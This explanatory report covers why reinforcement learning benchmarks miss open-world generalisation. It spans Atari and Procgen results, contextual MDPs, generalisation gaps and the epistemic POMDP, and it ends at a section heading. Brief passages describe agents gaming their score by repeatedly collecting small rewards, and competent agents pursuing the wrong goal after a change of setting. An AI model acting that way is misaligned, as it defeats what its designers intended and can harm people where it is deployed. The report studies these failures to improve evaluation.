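# Open-World Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning: Why Benchmarks Miss It and How Visually Varied Worlds Could Test It

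## Reinforcement learning benchmarks and the trouble with fixed levels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The field has no agreed definition of open-world generalisation. In this report, it means that a program keeps its skill, its intended goal and its safety limits in places whose look, layout, objects or rules its trainers did not list in advance. Most standard tests do not measure this, because they score a program in the same places where it learned, or in new places that come from the same generator.

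### The vocabulary, in a small platform game

A very small platform game can illustrate the basic terms. A figure starts on tile 0 of a strip of ground, and a flag stands on tile 20. Tiles 6 and 13 are pits. Two buttons control the figure. *Right* moves it one tile, and *jump* moves it two tiles, over the tile in between. Each tile gained earns one point, and reaching the flag earns ten more. Falling into a pit earns nothing and ends the game.

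The program that presses the buttons is the *agent*, and the game is its *environment*. The *state* is the complete description of the game at one moment, including where the figure stands, where the pits are, and how much time has passed. An agent that plays from pixels receives an *observation* instead of the state. The observation is the picture on the screen, which may leave things out (a pit beyond the edge) and may include things that don't affect play, such as clouds or a score counter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes observations as derived from a hidden world state, though theorists often assume for simplicity that the two are the same.

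An *action* is one button press, and the *reward* is the number of points that follows it. An *episode* is one playthrough, from reset until the agent reaches the flag or falls. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode; a perfect episode here has a return of 30. During training, most algorithms give later rewards less weight through a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so the agent maximises R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. With γ = 0.99 and 18 presses from start to flag, the flag's ten points are worth about 8.4 at the start. The reported score is usually the undiscounted return.

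The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. It takes in the observation, often with some memory of earlier ones, and outputs an action or a probability for each action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights to increase the return. A *level* is one instance of an environment with a fixed layout, appearance and starting state.

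### How Atari games became the standard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their methods. The most widely used one in this field is the Arcade Learning Environment. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built it by wrapping an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, in software that turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The observation is a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, the agent has 18 joystick actions, the reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next, and an episode runs from reset to game over. They chose Atari games because the games are varied, interesting to people, and made by outsiders who were not trying to favour any algorithm.

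Raw scores do not compare across games: a professional player gets about 15 points in Pong and over 42,000 in Seaquest. In 2015 Google DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, a single algorithm that learned 49 of the games from pixels with one set of tuning parameters. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, gave the formula that put its results on one scale:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

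Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 per cent and a professional games tester's score is 100 per cent. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference values for Breakout as 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent with 16.1 points therefore scores 50 per cent, and one with 400 points scores about 1,383 per cent. DQN scored above 75 per cent in more than half of its games.

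The scale depends heavily on who the human is. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner, who averaged 156 points in Seaquest, where the professional reference is 42,054.7. Their best learning agent scored 665, which is about four times the beginner's result but only about 1.4 per cent on the professional scale.

Five years after DQN, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported in *Agent57* the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games of the usual set, though they acknowledged that the reference may underestimate what people can do. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *JEDI* (2026), which studies agents that train with a learned model of the game, reports human-normalised Atari scores as a main result. *AtariBench* (2026) uses the same games to test vision-language models, which take in images and text, and replaces the old game-over rule with a fixed 30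 seconds of play.

### Testing on the training set

Reinforcement learning researchers usually train an agent on a game and then report its score on that same game. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, a score on the training examples would be little evidence that the program can generalise. A program that had stored every training photograph with its label would get all of them right but could not label a new one. Supervised learning researchers therefore train on some of the examples and report the score on the rest.

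Bellemare and colleagues called it poor practice to train and evaluate on the same data, and they proposed tuning a method on five games and then testing it on fifty others. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the rest. This split guards against an algorithm whose settings suit only a few games, but on each of the fifty test games the agent still trained for 5,000 episodes and then played its 500 evaluation episodes in the same game.

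Testing an agent on the same game it trained on is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, which is what the benchmark's designers wanted to do. A score on Breakout shows how well an algorithm can learn Breakout from scratch. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) even recommended reporting the average score from the last episodes of training, on the ground that a learner should do well while it learns. The score becomes misleading when readers take it as a measure of what the trained agent can do in general. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) complained that research in the field tends to "train on the test set".

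Researchers now use both practices. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports Atari results of the older kind alongside results on Procgen, a set of games whose levels a program generates from random seeds. On Procgen, the agents train on the first 200 levels of each game and are tested only on later ones.

### Three agents with the same score

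Suppose three agents have trained on the small platform game, always on the same level, with pits at tiles 6 and 13. The artist happened to draw clouds over tiles 5 and 12, where the figure has to jump.

The list agent replays 18 stored button presses (five *right*, one *jump*, five *right*, one *jump*, six *right*) without using the screen. The cloud agent jumps whenever a cloud is overhead and otherwise goes right. The pit agent jumps when the next tile is a pit. The table gives their returns on the training level, on the same level when the game ignores the first button press, and on a new level with pits at tiles 4 and 11 and clouds over tiles 9 and 16.

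| Agent | Training level | First press ignored | New level |
|---|---|---|---|
| List agent | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud agent | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Pit agent | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A well-known algorithm called the Brute is similar to the list agent. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same button presses from the same start lead to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues describe how the Brute exploits this by recording every sequence it has tried, following the best one so far, and occasionally trying a random variation. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

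Cloud agents also occur in practice. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the platform game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and mapped which parts of the screen affected their choices. The timer and scoreboard had a strong effect, as did clouds and background textures, all of which change as the character advances. An agent trained with only the scoreboard as its observation still reached the full training reward of 5,000. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised scores on unseen levels by about 10 per cent, which suggests that relying on it had harmed generalisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar cue in Pong, where agents use the position of the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is.

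*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) shows how badly performance can fall on new levels. Agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on it, but often did worse than random play on other levels of the same game.

### Random repeats and random starts

The early remedies targeted the list agent. Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions*, in which the game has a 25 per cent chance at every time step of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. This cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN, which responds to the screen, went from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders, a difference well within the noise.

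Other groups varied the starting point. With no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of frames before playing; with human starts, it takes over partway through a recorded human game. Machado and colleagues object that both leave the game deterministic from then on, so methods like the Brute still do well, and that the initial wait has no effect in Freeway. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that no-op starts nonetheless remained common. Sticky actions are now the default in the Arcade Learning Environment. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, their 25 per cent probability is the highest at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls.

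Even against stored sequences the protection is incomplete. Nichol and colleagues used a variant of sticky actions in their own Sonic benchmark and tried a script that ignores the screen, explores by a simple rule and replays whichever sequences have earned most on average. It scored 1,904. PPO, a standard learning algorithm that does use the screen, scored 1,489 when it learned each test level from scratch. (Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, beat both with 2,749, and people averaged 7,438.)

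None of these measures addresses the larger problem of the cloud agent. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested this with simple mazes in which the best possible return is 2.1. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, and the best agents in every group reached 2.1 in training. On unseen mazes, agents with one common type of network averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. When the researchers added sticky actions, random starting positions or both to the training mazes, the agents' scores stayed high. Sticky actions therefore barely distinguished agents that had learned to handle mazes from those that had memorised ten of them.

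In a harsher version of the experiment, each object in a training maze had a random positive or negative reward that stayed fixed for that maze, so there was no general rule to learn. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes still collected a reward of about 2.0 in training, but slightly less than zero on new mazes. Sticky actions and random starts during training did not prevent this kind of memorisation.

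A repeated button press or a shifted start puts the agent in a slightly different position within the same level, but the layout, artwork, objects and rules stay the same. A neural network that has learned the level can handle such small displacements. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers should keep separate training and test levels even when the environment is noisy.

### What a high score leaves open

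Memorisation can be useful. A robot arm that repeats one weld on a fixed production line may need little else, and Zhang and colleagues point out that people rely on muscle memory all the time. But people can also notice when a routine has stopped working and reconsider it, and a fixed-level score doesn't show whether an agent can do the same.

This matters for safety as soon as somebody deploys the agent. Zhang and colleagues mention that researchers were already applying reinforcement learning to healthcare, finance, power grids and traffic control. In these areas, an agent will meet scenes that nobody listed in advance, and a high score on fixed levels is no evidence of how it will behave in them. Two of the three agents in the table have perfect training scores but walk into the first pit of the new level.

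Watching an agent play does not reliably show what information it uses. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers added a strip of "hint pixels" to the top of the Atari screen that encoded an expert's preferred move. Some agents trained with these hints, and others with random pixels in the same place. All of them reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their behaviour. To do so, they needed a map of which pixels influenced the agents' choices.

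The score is also a narrow measure of behaviour on the training level. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its points by repeatedly collecting the same small rewards, without pursuing what a human player would call the aim of the game. And when the list agent falls into a pit, it misses out only on the points it had yet to earn, because the score does not measure harm separately.

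Researchers have since built benchmarks that test agents on game levels withheld from training, and others that change the look or rules of a familiar game in a controlled way. Others test which goal an agent pursues when cues that agreed during training no longer do, whether it stays within its safety limits in a new environment, and how well it performs in entire worlds it has never seen.

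## What open-world generalisation means and what theory says about it

### Three uses of "open world"

In video games, an open world is one that the player can roam freely, taking on objectives in any order, as is typical of *Minecraft*. The term describes the game's design, so an agent tested in an open-world game does not necessarily face unfamiliar situations. For example, a researcher can train and test an agent on the same *Minecraft* map.

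Roboticists use "open-world generalisation" for robots that work in places they have not seen. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents a Physical Intelligence model that controls mobile robots with arms. The researchers sent the robots into three real homes absent from the training data and told them to put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and items in a drawer. The score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50 per cent. The robots succeeded fairly consistently, though they could not manage some drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. The model learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, but a reinforcement learning agent could face the same test.

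A separate line of research studies sudden novelty, where objects or rules change without warning. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a new region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, its sonar readings become distorted, and chemicals near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. The vehicle has to notice that something has changed and revise what it knows, with little experience to go on.

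DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme on this problem from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, illustrate its eight types of novelty with chess. In one, rooks and bishops swap starting positions. In another, capturing a piece also removes the piece that made the capture. Ten teams built agents and six other teams ran the evaluations, with a firewall between the two groups so that the designers could not prepare for particular changes. One of the main measures was

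novelty reaction performance = agent's performance after the change / baseline agent's performance before it

where the baseline is a strong agent with no machinery for handling novelty. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes the same idea to language-model agents that work through a computer terminal, and changes the software around them.

### A working definition

None of these uses quite covers what matters for a safe agent. The working definition therefore requires an agent to act skilfully, pursue the intended goal and stay within safety limits under variations that the trainers did not enumerate.

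A robot that clears tables keeps its skill in a new kitchen if it can still grip and carry plates. It keeps its goal if it brings them to the sink, rather than to the corner where the sink stood in every training kitchen. A competent agent that heads for the corner shows goal misgeneralisation. The robot stays within its safety limits if the number of broken glasses, or of collisions with people, stays under a preset maximum. A robot that stands still breaks nothing, but it has lost its skill. The percentage of steps completed in the three homes measures only skill.

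"Did not enumerate" is a stricter condition than "has not seen". A freshly generated game level is new to the agent, but the designers wrote the generator and fixed its range. DARPA's firewall comes closer to the definition, because the people who built the agents did not know what the evaluators would change. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines novelty relative to the agent, as something it has not experienced and cannot derive from what it knows. The paper notes that the height of a lamp may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner without affecting its work. An agent should ignore such changes, and the cloud agent in the platform game failed because it reacted to one.

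Tests of generalisation also differ in how much practice the agent gets after a change. DARPA's agents could recover over a long series of games after each change. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this difference to separate zero-shot generalisation from transfer learning and meta-learning, which usually allow several practice episodes in the new setting. A zero-shot agent has to cope within its first episode, though it may use its memory to adapt during that episode. The zero-shot condition is the natural one for safety limits, because later improvement does not undo an injury the robot causes in its first episode.

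### The contextual decision process

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. A single level of the platform game is one MDP.

Generalisation involves many levels, so *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on the contextual MDP, which extends the MDP with a set C of contexts and a probability distribution p(c) over them. One context c is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. The context determines the starting states, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent observes. Only the available actions are the same in every context.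 The agent may or may not see the context.

In Procgen, the context is a level's random seed. In medicine, it could be the patient, since patients respond differently to treatment and their records only partly explain why. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to heating and ventilation with a benchmark of 6,000 simulated buildings, where the context consists of fixed attributes such as the window-to-wall ratio.

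To set up a test, researchers choose a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. Write R(π, C) for the expected return of policy π, averaged over contexts drawn from C. The aim is to make R(π, C_test) as high as possible after training only on C_train. The generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

### What can vary, and how far

Kirk and colleagues sort the differences between contexts into four kinds and count how many of 55 published environments offer each. Most environments offer more than one.

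| What varies | Example in the platform game | Environments (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The pits are at other tiles | 42 |
| Observation | The clouds move, or the scene is at night | 29 |
| Reward | The ten points are for a coin, not for the flag | 20 |
| Dynamics | *Jump* covers three tiles instead of two | 19 |

The imbalance exists because rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. When the reward varies, the agent also usually needs some indication of the current goal, because otherwise no single policy could do well in every context. Taboga and colleagues also test a change of controls, which the contextual MDP leaves out. Their agent learns to set only the air flow in a building, using five controls, and then has to set both air flow and air temperature, using ten.

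The four kinds describe what changes but not how far the test is from training. In the mildest case, training and test contexts come from the same distribution, as when both sets of seeds are drawn at random from one generator. A researcher who can set the factors directly can create harder tests. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training includes friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. Testing at friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is *interpolation*, since training covered that friction range at the same gravity. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is *recombination* (the survey's term is combinatorial interpolation), because the agent has met both values but never together. Friction 0.2 is *extrapolation*, because friction never fell below 0.5 in training.

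Friction has an order, so it makes sense to speak of values between or beyond those in training. Wall textures have no such order, and nothing lies between brick and grass. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be the easiest test, followed by new combinations that involve unordered factors, then extrapolation along an ordered factor. Extrapolation to a wholly new value of an unordered factor, such as an unfamiliar type of object, comes last, and they see no reason to expect standard methods to manage it. (A generator that accepts nothing but a seed makes these distinctions hard to test.)

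### When a small gap means nothing

The generalisation gap is popular because it separates how well an agent generalises from how well it plays. Used alone, it can give a good score to an agent that plays badly. Suppose the platform game has two training levels, with the first pit at tile 6 and tile 4, and two test levels, with the first pit at tile 5 and tile 3. Each level is equally likely.

An agent that only presses *right* walks into the first pit every time. It earns 5 and 3 points in the two training levels, averaging 4, and 4 and 2 points in the two test levels, averaging 3, so its generalisation gap is 1. A second agent reaches the flag in both training levels and one test level, earning the full 30 points each time. In the other test level, it falls into a later pit, at tile 15, after earning 14 points. It averages 30 points in training and 22 in the test, so its gap is 8.

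| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap | Falls per training episode | Falls per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always *right* | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second agent | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The useless agent scores better if we compare only the gap between training and test. The same happens when we measure safety by falls per episode. The useless agent falls in every episode of both training and test, so its gap is zero. The second agent averages half a fall more per episode at test than in training, yet it is the safer of the two in absolute terms.

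Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of about zero. They recommend judging agents by test performance first and using the gap as supporting evidence. The gap is useful because someone who must rely on an agent in a new place may prefer one whose performance there will stay close to what the trainers measured, even if its average return is somewhat lower.

### Why no guarantee covers every new context

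No training method can guarantee success in arbitrary new contexts. For example, a new level of the platform game might have a blue tile at position 8 and a white tile at position 9, when neither colour appeared in training. If blue tiles are pits and white tiles are solid ground, a figure on tile 7 has to jump to the white tile. If white tiles are the pits and blue tiles are solid, it has to walk onto the blue tile. The training levels are identical in both cases, so no amount of training on them can determine which action is right.

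Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects the new contexts to the old ones. Kirk and colleagues say, without a formal proof, that the structure of the contextual MDP alone is almost certainly too weak to support guarantees. The positive results all add an assumption. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that two methods that learn from recorded data can generalise if the environments are independent draws from one distribution. It also shows that learning from such data without information about the context does not generalise. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the context. Its method approximates both as linear near a training context and generates artificial experience for nearby contexts. Neither paper's assumption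 would help with the blue tile.

Very similar environments can still be hard to generalise across. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) considered environments with the same states and actions, nearly equal rewards and transition probabilities, and one shared policy that is nearly optimal from the starting state in all of them. They proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can find a policy that generalises without an impractical number of trials, even if each environment is easy to solve separately. They also give an efficient algorithm for environments with deterministic transitions, under the stronger condition that the shared policy is close to optimal from every state.

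### How a fully observed task becomes partly observed

The blue and white tiles also raise a different problem. The agent can see the whole screen, so nothing is hidden from it in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't know which world it is in. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a theory in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*.

Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels. Many candidate worlds M are compatible with D, each with its own rules for levels that the agent has not met. Given some prior beliefs, the evidence assigns each candidate a probability P(M | D). Testing the agent is then like playing a game in which chance picks one candidate world at the start of the episode, keeps it fixed, and does not tell the agent which one it picked. A decision problem with a hidden part of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process,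 or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the *epistemic POMDP*, because the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge and not from a limited view. The expected test return of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π), summed over all candidate worlds M

where J_M(π) is its expected return in world M.

Their illustration is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance that shows unambiguously where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to use the map. But if it has seen too few maps to read at least 95 per cent of new ones correctly, it would do better to peek.

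Ghosh and colleagues also turned a set of clothing photographs into a guessing game. The agent has up to 20 guesses to label each picture correctly and loses a point for each wrong one. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. When its best guess for a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of guesses. Two modified agents with identical training performance did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

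A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the evidence gives three labels probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. An agent that repeats its first guess is wrong 40 per cent of the time and then loses 20 points, so it loses 8 points on average. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely loses one point 30 per cent of the time and two points 10 per cent of the time, so it loses 0.5 points on average. Both agents lose nothing on the training pictures, where they know the answer.

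The theory also led to a training method. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each for straying from a combination of all four. On unseen levels, this method beat PPO in three of the four Procgen games they tried and matched it in the other. With only 50 training levels of the maze game, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, and the new method avoided this. The researchers acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate the full set of worlds compatible with the evidence.

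### What this implies for caution and for looking first

An agent that doesn't know which world it is in should sometimes choose an action that isn't the best choice in any of them. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with two equally likely worlds and three actions. *Stay* always earns 0. *Switch 1* earns 1 in world A and loses 2 in world B, and *switch 2* does the reverse. An agent that knew which world it was in would never stay. For an agent without that knowledge and without memory, either switch has an expected value of −0.5 per step, so staying is best. If each training level made clear which world it belonged to, the agent would not have learned to stay from any of them.

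Another of their results concerns rare disasters. Suppose an action earns 1 point in 99 per cent of the possible worlds and loses 200 in the other 1 per cent. Always taking it is the best policy in 99 per cent of worlds, but its expected value is 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01 per step. An agent that takes it at random half the time loses half as much on average. A high success rate across test environments is therefore weak evidence of safety when the failures are severe.

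In the game with two switches, an agent that can remember its rewards could try *switch 1* once, learn from the result which world it is in, and earn 1 point at every later step. The trial loses 0.5 points on average, and the next step more than makes up for it. If the wrong switch lost 100 points instead of 2, the trial would lose 49.5 on average, and the agent would need at least 50 further steps to make up the loss. If the wrong switch ended the episode and hurt somebody, the trial might not be worthwhile however many steps remained.

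So the theory favours gathering information when doing so has little downside and holding back when a wrong test could do lasting damage. *C-IDS* (2026) implements part of this idea with an algorithm that chooses policies by a weighted sum of expected reward and expected information about the hidden context. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP, notes that exploring at test time has its own drawbacks. An agent can safely look through a window, but it takes a risk if it steps on the blue tile to find out what it does. A test environment can show whether an agent would use a safe way to look before acting only if it provides one.

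The equation for J(π) holds only if the prior beliefs are right. If the agent's designers gave no probability to worlds in which blue tiles are pits, the theory's optimal policy may lead the agent into one. The epistemic POMDP specifies how an agent should act when it is uncertain about possibilities included in the prior, but open-world generalisation also concerns possibilities that the prior leaves out.

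### Can a finite test measure an open world?

A sceptic may object that "open-world" does not describe a measurable property. Evaluators can test only a finite list of cases, so an agent could pass them all and still fail in a kitchen it has not seen. Goel and colleagues themselves list the unbounded space of possible novelties among the reasons evaluation is hard.

The objection is right about any claim that an agent simply has open-world generalisation, but it is much weaker against comparisons. Researchers can order tests by their distance from training and report how performance falls as the distance grows, without testing every possible case. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* similarly treats open-world learning as a matter of degree, with weak, semi-strong and strong forms.

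The household robot experiments are an example of such measurements. Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested all of them in the same unseen mock homes. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes themselves. They also asked the robots to pick up named objects, some from categories in the training data and some from new ones. With more locations, performance improved on both, but more slowly on the new categories. This shows a difference between degrees of novelty, even though the set of homes was small.

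Distance is harder to define than the beam comparison suggests. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists measuring the similarity of two MDPs as an open problem. After four years of DARPA's programme, Holder and colleagues concluded that there is no clear way to predict how difficult a novelty will be, partly because the difficulty depends on the agent. Malik and colleagues' proof rules out the most obvious measure, closeness of rewards and transitions, as a general guide.

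When Black and colleagues left the web images and text out of training, their robots became significantly worse at handling objects from new categories. The researchers suspect that the web data had taught the model about such objects. A category can be absent from the robot's own experience but familiar from the web, so the distance between training and test depends on all the training data.

Evaluators can still measure distance on separate scales, such as how far friction lies outside the trained range, how many factors changed at once, or whether an object's category appeared in the training data. These scales do not add up to a single number, and a step on one need not be as hard as a step on another. But evaluators can test two agents with the same training data on the same steps, and record return, goal completion and cost separately at each. A separate team can then devise changes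 and keep them secret, to test what the scales leave out.

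## Tests on unseen levels of the same game

Procedural generation lets researchers test an agent on unseen levels without designing them by hand. A program uses a number, called the seed, to make every random choice in a level, such as where the pits are and which background appears. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others.

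### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it plays new levels as well as the training levels. In their game, CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right without touching fixed or moving obstacles, which kill it. The coin is the only reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so a randomly drawn test seed has about a one in 8.6 million chance of being among 500 training seeds.

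The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, from which each agent saw about two million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers compared DQN's three-layer image network with a deeper one called IMPALA. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for some of the set sizes.

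| Training levels | DQN network, training | DQN network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of the new ones. IMPALA's generalisation gap shrank from 33 percentage points at 100 levels to 2 at 4,000. The DQN network reached a similar gap at 16,000 levels, but about a third of the reduction came from a lower training score.

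Closing the gap took many more levels in a second game, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of maze around it and has to remember where it has been. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of those mazes and 68 per cent of new ones. The gap was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared only with 128,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to improve generalisation in agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Penalising large network weights helped, as did covering random rectangles of the screen during training. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than either. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, however, sticky actions had not stopped agents from memorising. The effect of random actions evidently depends on the game, and researchers need held-out levels to measure it.

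### The sixteen games of Procgen

CoinRun became the first game in Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In Miner, for example, a robot digs for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. In Heist, the player searches a maze for coloured keys that open the locks around a gem. The seed controls the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. All the games use the same 15 actions and 64 by 64 pixel images, so researchers can run one training program on all of them.

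The standard test has a hard and an easy version. In the hard version, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million time steps. In the easy version, they train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about an eighth of the computing power. In both versions, the agents then play levels drawn from the generator's full range.

When Cobbe and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose as the set grew past a certain size. The researchers suggest that a varied set includes easier levels, on which agents learn skills they can use on harder ones.

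Another of their experiments imitated Atari. Agents always started on the same first level and moved through the same sequence of levels until they failed. They became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, which the training scores had not revealed.

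Procgen combines results from its 16 games into one number using a normalised score like the one for Atari, but with different reference values and a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 corresponds to the return of an agent trained with its screen blacked out, and 1 to roughly the best achievable return. In CoinRun these returns are 5 and 10, so an agent that sees nothing still reaches the coin in about half of the levels.

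*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers evaluated the entries on four extra games they had created. This safeguard is similar to Bellemare and colleagues' split between tuning games and test games.

### Procgen scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores on unseen levels have risen since those first experiments, largely because of better networks. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, raised the mean normalised score on the easy version from 0.42 to 0.64. They gave the agent the last 16 frames instead of one and used a wider network that detects patterns across time as well as space. Their interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 0.70.

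Another improvement began with a programming mistake that removed most of one layer of an IMPALA network. The agent still played well, so Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, replaced the large list of numbers feeding that layer with a short list of averages. This made the network less sensitive to where on the screen an object appears. Their largest version scored 17 per cent higher than IMPALA on unseen levels with 35 per cent fewer parameters.

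In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) combined this network with sharper images. At 112 by 112 pixels, it reached an interquartile mean of 0.674 on unseen levels, against 0.527 for IMPALA at its own best resolution. The 0.674 isn't directly comparable with the 0.70 from 2024, because the two teams used different learning algorithms and averaged their scores differently. Most of the 2026 agents scored about 0.9 on the 200 training levels, and the best one still scored about 0.23 lower on unseen levels, more than six years after Procgen appeared.

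### Comparing the score with chance

An average over 16 games can hide a game in which the agents' training didn't help them on new levels. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents in eight of the games with an agent that presses buttons at random. In Heist, the trained agents solved about 29 per cent of the unseen levels and the random agent solved about 32 per cent, a difference well within the noise.

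These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, but longer training did not solve the problem. In runs of 25 million steps, the return on Heist's training levels rose to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels the agents earned 3.00 and random play earned 3.15, which gives no evidence that any of the agents' skill had transferred. The gap of 3.94 between their returns on training and unseen levels does not show this on its own.

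Keshari also found that scores can depend on how the tester chooses actions from a policy's output probabilities, which papers often don't report. The tester can either sample actions according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained networks earned 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play earned 1.17. An agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing move indefinitely. Nine of twelve published Procgen codebases did not explicitly set either rule where the evaluation runs. Keshari recommends reporting the rule, along with the random agent's return on both sets of levels.

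### Obstacle Tower and an unfamiliar style

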